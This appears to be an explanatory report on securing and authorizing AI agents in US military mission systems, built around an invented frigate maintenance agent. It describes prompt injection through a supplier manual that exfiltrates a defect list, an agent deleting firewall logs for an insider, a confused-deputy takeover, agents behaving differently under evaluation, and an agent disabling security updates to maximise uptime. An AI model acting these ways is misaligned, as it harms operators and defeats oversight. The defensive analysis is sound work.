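# Information assurance for AI-enabled mission systems: secure software, trusted platforms and patching

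## What are information assurance and an AI-enabled mission system?

Information assurance is the practice of protecting information, and the systems that store, process and carry it, so that people can safely depend on them. The usual American definition comes from the Committee on National Security Systems' *National Information Assurance (IA) Glossary* (2010), known as CNSSI 4009. The committee is the interagency body that sets security rules for US military and intelligence computing. NIST, the US standards institute, reproduces the definition as measures that defend information and the systems holding it "by ensuring their availability, integrity, authentication, confidentiality, and non-repudiation".

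A system has availability if authorised people can use it when their work requires it. Information or software has integrity if nobody has changed it without authority. Authentication checks that people are who they say they are, and that a device or message comes from where it appears to. Confidentiality keeps information from anyone without permission to read it. Non-repudiation means having strong enough evidence, such as a digital signature or a protected log, that whoever took an action cannot credibly deny it later. The definition's second sentence adds restoring systems after something has gone wrong.

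Much security writing covers only confidentiality, integrity and availability, and US military rules often do the same. For example, under the Department of Defense's *DoD Vulnerability Management* (2020), staff judge the likely harm from a weakness by those three alone. Authentication and non-repudiation matter more than usual when an AI agent is involved, because an agent is software that takes actions, often under somebody else's authority.

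### A change of name

In March 2014, the US Department of Defense replaced the term "information assurance" with "cybersecurity" in *Cybersecurity* (2014), an instruction that binds every part of the department. It took the new term's definition from a 2008 presidential directive. The Navy's chief information officer said in *DoD Instructions Lead to Change in Cybersecurity Term* (2014) that the change was made because the new term covered more than the old one. But the two definitions are close. The new one, which appears in Health.mil's *Cybersecurity* (2015), a glossary entry for the military health system, covers everything from preventing damage to computers and communications to restoring them, and it ends with the same five properties as the old one. The Navy's comparison quoted only the first sentence of the old definition and left out the sentence that already covered restoration.

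The old name is still common in official documents. CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025) maps current policy for the US Department of War, a name the Department of Defense has also used since September 2025. It lists a joint staff instruction titled "Information Assurance (IA) and Computer Network Defense" alongside the instruction on cybersecurity. For patching, the most important remaining use of the old name is the Information Assurance Vulnerability Alert (IAVA), a military notice that orders units to fix a particular weakness. Britain changed its vocabulary at about the same time. CESG, Britain's national technical authority for information assurance, became part of the new National Cyber Security Centre in 2016.

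### Systems that a mission depends on

A mission system is one whose failure would stop or degrade an operation that an organisation exists to carry out. Examples include a warship's engine controls and a power grid's control room. The closest term in the Department of Defense's 2014 instruction is "platform information technology", which means hardware and software built into special-purpose systems, dedicated to them, or "essential in real time" to their mission.

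An office can usually shut down its mail server for an hour on a Sunday night, but a ship's radar crew may go weeks without a time when they can safely restart their system. A restart would disrupt the operation, so somebody with authority over the operation has to approve it. This is why the same instruction calls for operational resilience as well as protection, meaning that a system should resist or absorb an attack or a fault, and recover from it, without losing the ability to do its job.

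Office security also depends on a permanent connection. Sensors send data to a central team, which sends back corrections. A vehicle or vessel in a conflict may lose that connection because an enemy is jamming it, or may switch it off to avoid detection.

Mission systems can also stay in service for decades, outlasting several operating systems and sometimes the companies that wrote their software. The US Air Force still flies B-52 bombers that Boeing built in the early 1960s, whereas Microsoft supported Windows 10 for about ten years.

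### Military agents before language models

An early military design for AI agents started from platforms of this kind, cut off from help. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) described software that would hunt enemy malware on a single vehicle, vessel or drone. The NATO research group behind it began work in 2016 and issued the revised text in September 2019. The group wanted a reference architecture, a common template of functions and components, so that agents from different member countries could work together.

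Kott and colleagues argued that enemy malware would get into friendly networks and that an agent on the platform would have to do most of the work of dealing with it alone. Communications would be too unreliable for a distant team of analysts to respond, or absent altogether, and the people on board would be unlikely to have the skill or the time. Kott and colleagues divided the agent's work into five functions: sensing the state of the system, planning and choosing actions, carrying them out, collaborating with other agents, and learning. For learning, they suggested methods such as comparing a new attack with stored cases or training a neural network to estimate the reward from each possible action. Their proposal did not include large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's agents.

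They acknowledged that an agent that deletes or quarantines software may break a friendly computer, and they did not guarantee that it would preserve the availability or integrity of friendly data. To limit the danger, they proposed confining destructive actions to the computer on which the agent runs, under rules of engagement, and letting a remote controller observe, redirect and update the agent whenever a link exists. They argued that the remaining risk has to be weighed against the death or destruction that could follow if the agent does nothing. They knew of no working agent with the abilities they described.

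According to Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, Army Cyber Command trains agents for jobs such as network analyst in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and then lets them work in the Army's own network under human oversight. The Army is also contracting for more of them. Other agents have roles closer to combat. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported on one for choosing targets.

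### The parts of an agent

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written jointly with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent as a language model together with external tools and data sources, memory and planning workflows. Engineers commonly call the ordinary software that joins these pieces the "harness". It assembles the model's input text, runs the actions the model requests, and enforces limits. All of this runs on an infrastructure layer of hardware, operating system, network and hosting services.

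Suppose a navy frigate uses an agent to plan maintenance. The model runs on an onboard server because the satellite link to shore is intermittent. The agent can search a database of spare parts and draft work orders, but an engineering officer must approve any order that takes equipment out of service.

| Part | What it does | On the invented ship |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Turns text into a proposed next step | A language model stored and run on board |
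| Harness | Supplies context, runs tool calls, enforces limits | A program that checks each request, waits for the officer's approval and keeps a log |
| Tools | Read or change other systems | The parts database and the work-order tool |
| Memory | Holds information between jobs | Notes on earlier faults and repairs |
| Infrastructure layer | Hosts the model and the harness | The server, its operating system, the ship's network and the link to shore |

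A sailor reports that a cooling pump is vibrating. The harness combines the report with the agent's standing instructions, a description of the two tools and any notes on that pump, and passes the whole text to the model. The model outputs a request to look up a bearing in the parts database. The harness checks that the agent has permission for the search, runs it, and adds the result to the text. On the next pass, the model drafts a work order, which the harness sends to the officer. The model only produces text, and it can affect the pump, the database or the network only when the harness acts on that text.

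### How each property can fail

Availability fails if the agent gets stuck in a loop. The model repeats the same request, the harness keeps running it, and the server has no capacity left when the crew needs an urgent order. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a larger scenario in which several agents pass unclear tasks back and forth until they strain the whole system.

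Integrity fails if the model produces a part number that does not exist and the harness saves it to memory, so that next month's plan starts from a false record. Authentication fails if an intruder on the ship's network copies the agent's secret key and issues work orders with it. The five countries' agencies single out keys that organisations share among several agents or never change.

The confidentiality case is an attack called prompt injection, which is specific to language models. For example, a supplier's repair manual might contain a hidden line telling any AI system to attach the ship's list of defects to its next parts request. The model receives its instructions and the manual as one body of text, and its design doesn't guarantee that it will treat the hidden line as content rather than an instruction. If the model follows that line, the defect list leaves the ship and an adversary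 learns which equipment is out of action.

A scenario from the agencies, with little adaptation, shows how non-repudiation can fail. A malicious insider asks an agent that installs patches to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because the organisation has given it write access across the file system, even though the insider had no right to order the log cleanup. This removes evidence that investigators would need.

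These examples are illustrations, and the agencies do not present them as incidents. Engineers have standard remedies for the loop, the stolen key and the deleted log: a cap on repeated calls, keys that expire quickly, and logs that the agent cannot alter. The false part number and the agent's obedience to the manual are harder to fix because they begin in the model, which consists of billions of numbers set by training and has no faulty line that an engineer could find and correct. The harness can still limit the damage, for instance by rejecting any part number that is missing from the database.

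The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want organisations to manage AI agents within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, because they see AI systems as IT systems that run on the same hardware and networks as other IT systems. They also acknowledge that security tools for agents have gaps, that standards are immature, and that controls designed for human staff do not always work for agents.

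### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, and an exploit is the code or technique for doing so. Publicly known vulnerabilities normally receive a number in a shared catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that a supplier, a scanning program and a ship's crew can all refer to the same flaw. For example, CVE-2021-44228 is a flaw in Log4j, a logging component used in a vast range of products. A zero-day vulnerability is one that was previously unknown, so defenders have no patch ready.

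A patch is a change to software, configuration or firmware (the low-level code stored in a device) that removes a vulnerability or defect. The Department of Defense distinguishes remediation, which eliminates the vulnerability, from mitigation, which reduces its impact but leaves the flaw in place. For example, the frigate may receive a short warning at sea over a link too weak to carry a patch of several gigabytes. The crew can mitigate at once by cutting the agent's server off from everything except the parts database, then remediate when the patch arrives.

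Publishing a flaw informs attackers as well as defenders. The inspector general's office of the US Department of War reviewed twelve of its own reports on vulnerabilities and patching and concluded that adversaries can now target a known weakness within hours, where they once needed weeks (DoW OIG, 2026). It gives no measurements of that speed, but it offers more concrete evidence that defenders are slow. The military's own IT agency had offered staff mobile applications with known vulnerabilities, including one, published by NIST in August 2020, that let attackers run malicious code.

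AI agents can introduce new weaknesses even when they are used for defence. In Lawrence's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026), an Army official said, "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed".

### Trusted and trustworthy

Security engineers call a component "trusted" if the security of other things depends on it, whether or not it deserves that trust. A component that does deserve it is "trustworthy", and assurance is the work of finding out whether it does. An older edition of the CNSS glossary defines assurance as a "measure of confidence" that a system's security features correctly enforce its security policy. It defines assured software as software whose development and testing give enough confidence in its trustworthiness for the intended use. Checking has to start from a component that engineers assume behaves correctly. This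 component, usually a chip, is called a root of trust.

In another of the five countries' scenarios, an organisation gives an agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts so that it can approve purchases. The organisation reviews those permissions once, at the start, and never checks again that the agent is trustworthy. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits all of the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Security engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which an attacker without authority gets a program with authority to act for them.

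A good record is one kind of evidence that an agent can be trusted. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said in October 2026 that none of the command's agents had strayed yet, and that it loosens their limits as they learn, Lawrence reported. Organisations extend trust to new staff in much the same way. But the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents built on language models may change their behaviour during an evaluation. If they do, a clean run in a sandbox proves less than it would for a person. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but in the same document they describe agents as already supporting mission-critical work.

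The frigate's crew trusts its agent from the first work order it accepts. Before then, evidence that the agent is trustworthy must satisfy the senior official who grants the authorization to operate, which is the formal decision to accept a system's security risk and let it run.

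## What must be shown before an AI system may operate?

In the US Department of Defense (DoD), a senior official must authorize every computer system before anyone may run it, including systems that contain AI. The *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025), which reached its second version in July 2025, explains how to apply this rule to AI that the department operates itself and AI that contractors operate on its behalf. The guide is advisory, so each military service can implement it in its own way, but authorization is compulsory.

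Authorization to operate comes through the Risk Management Framework, which NIST designed for all kinds of federal systems. Staff prepare, categorize the system by the harm its failure could do, select security controls, implement them, and assess whether they work. An official then decides whether to authorize the system, and staff monitor it for as long as it runs.

### One authorization for the whole system

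DoD divides an AI system into an infrastructure layer and a model. The infrastructure layer goes through the whole framework and needs an authorization to operate. The model needs only an assessment, under a shorter procedure called Assess Only. Staff check the model's security and add the results to the host system's authorization package, the file of evidence the official uses to decide whether to authorize the system. An assessor reviews the complete package before that decision.

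An authorization covers everything inside a boundary, including the model, which is a component much like a database program. The model needs a computer to run it. The infrastructure layer supplies that computing power and most of the protection, which is why DoD compares the layer to a "security wrapper".

The harness is the most important software to examine in an agent, because the model can act only through it, but this division has no separate category for it. DoD describes five kinds of deployment, which differ mainly in where the model runs, and none is specific to agents. Staff would presumably assess the harness as an application inside the boundary, since DoD expects them to scan any application that supports the model.

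Suppose the frigate with the maintenance agent belongs to the US Navy. The system's owner could draw the boundary around the onboard server, its operating system, the harness and the model. The parts database belongs to a separate logistics system with its own authorization. The two owners therefore need an interconnection security agreement, which sets the technical and security terms of the link.

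### Categories, controls and inheritance

To categorize the system, staff list the types of information it handles. They then rate how much harm would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, usually as low, moderate or high. On the frigate, the owner might rate confidentiality high because the agent holds a list of defects. Integrity might be moderate, because a false part number could put the wrong bearing in a pump. Availability might be low, because the crew can plan repairs by hand for a few days. These ratings could be wrong if the Navy later let the agent read data on ammunition stocks. DoD recommends reviewing them at every reauthorization or sooner.

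The ratings determine a starting set of controls from CNSSI 1253, a catalogue for national security systems that DoD applies to all of its systems. The guide adds lists of controls to prioritize in AI systems, and the main change in its second version was to include controls for models. For deployed systems, the lists include input validation, output filtering and an emergency shutoff, which would all help against a misbehaving agent.

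Other parts of the lists suit agents less well. General event logging and non-repudiation are priorities during development but not after deployment, when an agent begins to take actions that somebody may need to trace. The starting set should still include them. The model's list also contains controls that a model cannot carry out, such as logging users out after a period of inactivity, which the harness or the operating system has to do.

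The owner can tailor the controls, but must document each departure in the system's security plan so that the official can see it. The owner can also inherit controls that another system provides. The frigate's server sits in a locked compartment and the ship's network already filters traffic, so the agent's owner can cite both instead of building them again. The model can inherit protection from the infrastructure layer in the same way. Inheritance saves a lot of work, but a flaw in the ship's network filter then exposes every system that relies on it.

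### Evidence about the model

The evidence for a model includes who supplied it, how its developers trained it, the results of scans and security tests, and records of later changes. DoD also wants a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of components. Staff review the code and check that nobody has altered the software or the model.

DoD acknowledges that there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to how much evidence is enough. It advises data scientists to agree with the official on what must be shown at each checkpoint before a model moves to the next stage. This gives the official a lot of discretion, and two officials could reasonably reach different decisions about the same model.

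The official is not responsible for the model's performance, although DoD wants performance figures to inform the decision. This division of responsibility is hard to maintain for an agent. If the frigate's model outputs a made-up part number and the harness writes it into a work order, that is both a performance failure and a loss of integrity.

### Findings that nobody can fix yet

Each round of testing includes scans of the infrastructure layer and the supporting application, if there is one. If a scan finds a high or critical weakness, administrators fix it, and then data scientists retest the model in case the fix has affected it. If the administrators cannot fix the weakness before deployment, the official can refuse authorization or accept the risk and justify that choice in a plan of action and milestones, which records known weaknesses and the work that will fix them.

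For example, a scan might find a critical flaw in the program that runs the frigate's model, with the supplier's patch three months away. The plan would record the flaw, the person responsible and the expected date. Meanwhile the crew could block the program's network port to everything except the harness. The official might then let the ship sail with the agent running. Systems that skipped steps or lack adequate evidence can receive only a limited authorization with conditions.

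The official can even accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system, with a written justification and a formal exception to policy. A ship that must stay silent for weeks might need such an exception because its AI system could not be monitored from shore.

A plan of action works well for a flaw that somebody will eventually fix, but badly for prompt injection, because no supplier can give a date for a fix. The official would have to accept that weakness for as long as the model is in use and judge whether the limits in the harness make it tolerable.

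### What triggers a new authorization

Adding a model to an approved system typically does not require a new authorization. Staff put the new model through the Assess Only process, scan it and add the evidence to the existing package. If the system's risk has changed, the system should get a new authorization. The official makes the final decision on whether the risk has changed. Staff must also review the security controls at least once a year. Patches require their own retesting, and the military's vulnerability alerts apply to AI systems as they do to other systems.

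The presumption against a new authorization is reasonable for a model that sorts images of rust. It is riskier for an agent, because replacing the model replaces the component that chooses actions. The frigate's next model might use the same two tools in combinations that nobody tested. By contrast, adding a third tool that sent orders straight to a supplier ashore would plainly change the risk, because a mistake or an attack could then have effects beyond the ship.

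Some models continue to learn after deployment. DoD lists continued training among the threats to deployed systems, but it treats when to stop the learning as an operational risk decision for the organisation that uses the model.

### Weapons and edge devices

A weapon system that uses AI goes through the same full authorization. DoD counts weapons as control systems, meaning computers that operate physical equipment, so staff also consult its security requirements for control systems. They must also follow its directive on autonomy in weapons. The AI model inside the weapon still gets only an assessment. A targeting model therefore gets the same kind of cybersecurity check as a maintenance model. The extra scrutiny of the weapon comes from the system's authorization and the autonomy directive.

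Edge devices are computers that process data close to where sensors collect it, such as a small processor on a drone. Some have their own authorization package, which also holds the model's evidence. Others are components that staff have approved through Assess Only, and the evidence for the device and the model goes into the same package. On the frigate, a vibration sensor with a small built-in model might be one of these components.

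### A replacement for the framework

In September 2025 the department announced that a new process, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, would replace the Risk Management Framework. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework*, the department criticised the old process as "overly reliant on static checklists and manual processes" and said it left systems vulnerable to sophisticated adversaries and delayed secure equipment. The department wanted systems to be assessed continuously and automatically rather than at a single point in time.

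The department's chief information officer (CIO) set out five phases in a one-page diagram. DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* pairs each phase with steps of the old framework:

| New phase | Old steps | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Prepare, categorize, select | A team chooses functional, security and survivability requirements |
| Build | Implement | Engineers implement them and begin supplying monitoring data |
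| Test | Assess | Testers look for flaws, with penetration tests for high-risk systems |
| Onboard | Authorize | A cybersecurity provider reviews the risk and connects the system fully or partially |
| Operations | Monitor | Staff watch automated alerts, and a watch officer can disconnect a system |

The largest practical change is meant to be continuous authorization, in which a system keeps its approval by supplying live evidence of its security. Shery Thomas, a Navy IT officer, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense* that the biggest hurdle was getting people to stop thinking in terms of "a three-year approval process". DoD's Tailoring Guide left the criteria for AI to be finished later. Continuous authorization also suits a data centre better than a warship, because a ship hiding from an enemy cannot send live data to a dashboard ashore.

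According to AFCEA's *Defense Industry Welcomes Initial CSRMC Policy*, the construct began as a two-page outline and a graphic, and a government shutdown delayed its implementation plan and funding. It is unclear how much of it the department had put into practice by late 2026. Thomas's remarks that year were about what staff and suppliers still needed to change.

Several specialists doubted that the construct was new. Georgianna Shea of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense that it looked like existing processes under another name. Magdalena LoGrande, an engineer at the contractor Sigma Defense, raised the same question with AFCEA and said the old framework had lacked enforcement and support from leaders. The construct's phases closely match the old framework's steps, which supports the specialists' doubts. Staff can therefore still use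 the Tailoring Guide, which cites the old framework throughout.

Chris Usserman of the security company Infoblox raised the issue of older equipment. A new aircraft can follow the construct from its first design, but its supporting systems, like many mission systems, may have been approved years earlier. Extending the new requirements to them will depend on funding.

### What Congress has ordered

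Congress has also set deadlines of its own, and in section 1512 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 it ordered a department-wide security policy for AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists counterfeit parts, unauthorized access, data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data) and jailbreaks (inputs that make a model bypass its restrictions) among the risks the policy must cover. The policy must extend existing cybersecurity frameworks, so Congress did not ask for a separate approval process for AI.

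The act became law on 18 December 2025 and gave the department 180 days, until mid-June 2026. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, also lists a 31 August 2026 deadline for a report on threats and security measures. It is unclear whether the department met either deadline.

Section 1513 concerns AI that the department buys. *CMMC for AI?* (Ferraro, Growley and colleagues, 2026) explains that Congress told the department to write a framework for physical and cyber security and then add it to the defence procurement rules. The framework can then bind contractors through their contracts. The department must also weigh the cost of each security requirement against its benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

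A third provision, section 1532, excludes some systems before any assessment begins. It bars the Pentagon and its contractors from using AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, including DeepSeek's models, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The defense secretary can grant waivers case by case for purposes such as research or counterterrorism.

Congress also wants speed. The 2026 bill, as AFCEA described it, would require the services' chief information officers to set up a faster review for products that need an authorization to operate. In early proposals for the fiscal 2027 bill, a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee called for a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

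### Guidance written for agents

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, wrote their 2026 guidance specifically about AI agents. This non-binding guidance is for governments, critical infrastructure and industry.

The agencies sort the risks into five categories. Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its job needs, such as a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings. Design and configuration risks come from how engineers set up a system. In the agencies' example, a customer-support agent checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who has taken over a scheduling component then uses the outdated approval to reach customers' accounts.

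Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way its designers did not intend. An agent told to maximise uptime might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, which let an error in one spread to the rest. Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a decision, such as approving a payment, and nobody can later tell which one caused a mistake.

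The priority controls in DoD's guide include least privilege, access enforcement and configuration settings, so they match the first two categories well but the behaviour category less well. An assessor can check whether a permission setting is correct, but the Five Eyes agencies warn that an agent may respond differently to identical prompts.

An appendix lists what an organisation should have in place before it introduces agents. Most of it is ordinary good security, such as strong authentication, credentials that expire when a job ends, threat modelling and an incident response plan that staff have practised. A much more demanding item is that owners should include only components that they fully understand and whose risks they accept. Elsewhere the agencies describe agents' decision-making as opaque, so this requirement, read literally, would exclude every large language model. A workable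 reading is that the owner must understand what the model can affect, which depends on the harness and its tools.

NIST plans to publish control overlays, which are closer to a checklist. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of controls to a particular technology by selecting, changing or adding controls. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed overlays, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. Digital Health Insights gives office copilots and coding assistants as examples of single agents.

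Work on these overlays has been slow. NIST had aimed to publish a first draft for comment early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. A year later, the project page had a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications. The agent overlays were still proposals. In October 2026 NIST renamed the project after an executive order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The overlays will be voluntary. Until they are published, an official judging an agent has to adapt controls meant for AI in general.

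The European counterpart is ETSI EN 304 223, a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute that sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It is based on a voluntary British code of practice. An organisation can use it to specify what a supplier must do, but unlike the American process, it does not assign an official to accept the remaining risk of a particular system on a particular ship.

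### Does an authorization boundary fit an agent?

An authorization depends on knowing what is inside the system's boundary and what connects to it. Agents can make both uncertain because some choose their tools while they work, load new software packages or create other agents to do part of a job. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners note that tools may operate outside the part of the system that staff monitor, so the owner may not be able to account for what they do.

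DoD already requires owners to have interconnection agreements with external systems, partly so that defenders do not mistake the AI's activity for an attack. Engineers can also enforce the boundary by giving the harness a fixed list of approved tools, as the Five Eyes agencies recommend. The frigate's agent has two tools, and both run on board. If the crew wants a third, someone has to request it, which gives the owner a chance to assess it before it is added.

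This answer does not work for an agent that browses the web, since a web page has no owner who could sign an agreement. It works only partly for the frigate. The agreement governs the link to the parts database, but a supplier's manual can arrive over an approved link and still contain a hidden instruction. If the model obeys that instruction, a well-drawn boundary only limits where the defect list can go.

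### Does compliance show that a system would survive an attack?

LoGrande told AFCEA that a system can be authorized but insecure, or very secure but unauthorized. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, reported evidence that officials can be badly wrong about security. Security Today's *DOD Weapon Systems Vulnerable to Cyber Threats, GAO Reports* (2018) said that testers used fairly simple tools to take control of weapon systems under development and operated largely undetected, while the programme officials whom the auditors met believed their systems were secure.

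Those results are old, and they concern officials' beliefs, not the value of a finished authorization. They also offer some support for checklists, because the testers succeeded partly through poor password management and unencrypted communications. Checklists cover both problems, and an honest assessment against the standard controls should have caught them.

DoD's process includes testing as well as documents. The Tailoring Guide lists penetration testing among its priorities for development, and DoD wants AI tested in conditions that represent a contested operation. The new construct adds stress testing before full operation, but AFCEA reported that industry was still waiting to learn how the department would conduct it. Michael Smith of the security company DigiCert expected the checklist to return anyway, because each control needs a test and a document to prove that somebody ran it.

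Shea criticized the build phase for having no measurable standard for survivability, the ability to keep a mission going through an attack. The department's own definition supports this. DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets*, a list of ten principles, describes cyber survivability in terms of encryption, multi-factor authentication, monitoring and incident planning. A system could have all four safeguards and still fail in the first hour of an attack.

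For the frigate, a more useful test would put a hidden instruction in a repair manual and record whether the defect list leaves the server. Another would shut the agent down without warning and measure how long the crew takes to produce a correct repair plan by hand. A good result would be better evidence than a completed form, although such tests cost more than a scan and their results are less reliable for an agent than for a radio. The Five Eyes agencies caution that current evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and capture only part of real conditions.

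Shea also worried that a watch officer who can disconnect a system during operations might do so at the wrong moment and remove something a commander needs. Thomas told GovCIO Media & Research about a less drastic response, in which a system that detects an anomaly reduces the danger by itself until a person steps in. The frigate's harness could do this by stopping the drafting of work orders while still allowing searches of the parts database.

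### Low-risk tasks and military use

The advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks is hard to reconcile with what armed forces are doing. Army Cyber Command already runs agents in the Army's network, and another American agent is meant to suggest targets to commanders. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of Defense, helped write the advice.

Part of the conflict disappears if risk depends on what an agent may do rather than where it works. An agent that reads network logs and reports to an analyst can do less harm than one that blocks traffic. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also recommend widening an agent's access in stages, with human approval for actions that have serious consequences. Those recommendations would have little purpose if agents were only ever given trivial work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has made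 secure use part of how the department defines responsible AI, an area where Lawfare found that the Pentagon and Congress appear to agree.

The frigate's agent has an arguably low-risk task, because it only drafts work orders and an officer approves any that take equipment out of service. The task is harder to describe as "non-sensitive", because the agent needs the list of defects, which is among the more sensitive documents on the ship. On a plain reading of the agencies' advice, the Navy should not use the agent. The official can authorize it anyway. The security plan must record every departure from a required control, but the advice is not a control, so this rule does not require the plan to record that the official departed from it.

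## How should an agent's software be built?

The official who authorizes the frigate's agent can have someone read the harness, but not the model, line by line. Much of the assurance that an owner can offer therefore comes from how engineers built the ordinary software. The main American guide to that work is NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, 2022). Version 1.1, published that year, was still the latest final version on NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* project page in August 2026, although NIST had planned to finish an update by March. The draft update is *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025).

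NIST's Secure Software Development Framework has four groups of practices: preparing the organisation, protecting code from tampering, producing well-secured software, and responding to vulnerabilities. It describes outcomes and leaves the choice of tools to the developer. NIST does not intend it as a checklist, so two suppliers can both follow it and do quite different amounts of work.

A companion profile, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), adds advice for organisations that train models, build software around them or buy the result. The company that writes the frigate's harness is in the second group and the Navy is in the third. The profile covers building a model into other software but not running the finished system, so it is more useful to the harness's developers than to the crew.

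NIST's guidelines do not automatically apply to national security systems, but the Pentagon has applied them through its own rules. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a Department of War instruction, requires secure development in line with three executive orders and the associated NIST standards.

### Start with what an attacker could reach

Threat modelling means working out, ideally before anyone writes code, what an attacker could reach, what they could do there, and how the design should stop them. For AI systems, NIST's profile adds threats such as poisoned training data, malicious content in inputs and outputs, and prompts that exhaust the system. A short threat model for the frigate might look like this:

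| Entry point | Possible attack | Limit in the design |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's repair manual | Hidden text steers the model | Text from a manual cannot choose a tool or a recipient |
| Fault report | A huge or looping request ties up the server | Caps on input length and on calls per job |
| Parts database | An intruder uses the agent's account to change stock records | The account can only read |
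| Work-order tool | An order skips the officer | The tool refuses any order that needs approval and lacks it |
| Memory | A planted note misleads later jobs | Each note carries its source and expires |

The profile also suggests checking that a model does not make significant security decisions without a person involved. On the frigate, the model therefore should not decide whether an order needs the engineering officer's approval. The harness can determine that by looking up the equipment in a fixed list.

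Someone other than the designer should then review the design. Version 1.2 of the framework would allow either a qualified person or an automated check, but the AI profile calls for both.

### Review, languages and tests

In code review, a person reads the code for mistakes, usually with help from static analysis, in which a program examines code without running it. In a harness, the most important code to review is the code that turns the model's text into an action. Booth and colleagues recommend structured input formats that software can easily check. A work order should therefore be a form with a part number, a quantity and an equipment code. If the model could send a free-form command, reviewers would have to anticipate everything it might contain.

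The draft also encourages developers to use languages that eliminate whole classes of vulnerability. Memory-safety flaws are the usual example. In C and C++, a programming mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite memory that the program should never access. Languages such as Rust, Python and Java prevent most of these errors. Google reported in 2024 that memory-safety flaws had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, after its engineers began writing most new code in memory-safe languages.

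Most harnesses are written in Python or TypeScript, so they already have this protection. The programs they rely on, including the software that runs the model and the libraries that open documents, often do not. For the frigate, replacing an old C library that reads suppliers' PDF files would probably help more than rewriting the harness.

Testing a harness is easier than testing an agent because engineers can replace the model with a small program that returns whatever text they choose, such as a request for a forbidden tool or an order for 40,000 bearings. They then check that the harness refuses, and the result is the same every time. They can also use fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of malformed input to find crashes. The framework's draft recommends adding a test for every reported vulnerability so that a later change does not bring it back. Tests with the real model are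 still necessary, and NIST's profile calls for repeating them after retraining or when the model gets a new data source.

### Prompts, tool definitions and secrets

Version control is a system that records every change to a file and who made it. The framework extends it from program code to configuration, with signed changes and an owner who approves other people's edits. An agent has other files to control, including prompts. Code.mil's *Play* on AI-assisted toolchains, part of a Pentagon guide for software teams, advises teams to version, audit and protect prompts as they would code.

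Tool definitions need the same treatment, because these short descriptions of what each tool does affect which one the model picks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. Somebody could therefore change an agent's behaviour by editing one sentence, without touching the code. The model, prompt, tool definitions and harness should share one release number, because a prompt that worked well with last year's model may work badly with this year's. Rollback then restores a combination that the engineers have tested.

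Secrets, such as passwords and access keys, should not be in any of these files. The draft framework would prohibit writing secrets into code, and the profile recommends continuously monitoring development environments for unencrypted secrets. The frigate's model sends a search request, and the harness adds the password when it contacts the database, so the model never receives the password and cannot reveal it.

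Logging makes this harder. The profile recommends logging every input and output, so a sailor who pastes a password into a fault report also puts it in the log. DoW requires logging that does not leak sensitive information. The harness can remove text that looks like a password before it writes the log, but it will miss some passwords.

### A login check that nobody wrote

Langflow is an open-source program for building agents by connecting boxes on a screen. Users can add their own components in Python, and the editor could send this code to a web address on the Langflow server for checking. As part of the check, the server executed the code's function definitions. Python runs some parts of a definition immediately, such as the expressions that set default values, so an attacker could put a command there and the server would run it.

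The server also did not require a login at that address, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run code on the machine and access its connected data sources. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists the flaw as CVE-2025-3248 in an entry dated 7 April 2025 and classes it as missing authentication for a critical function. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added an assessment that attackers were exploiting the flaw and could automate the attack, and that its technical impact was total.

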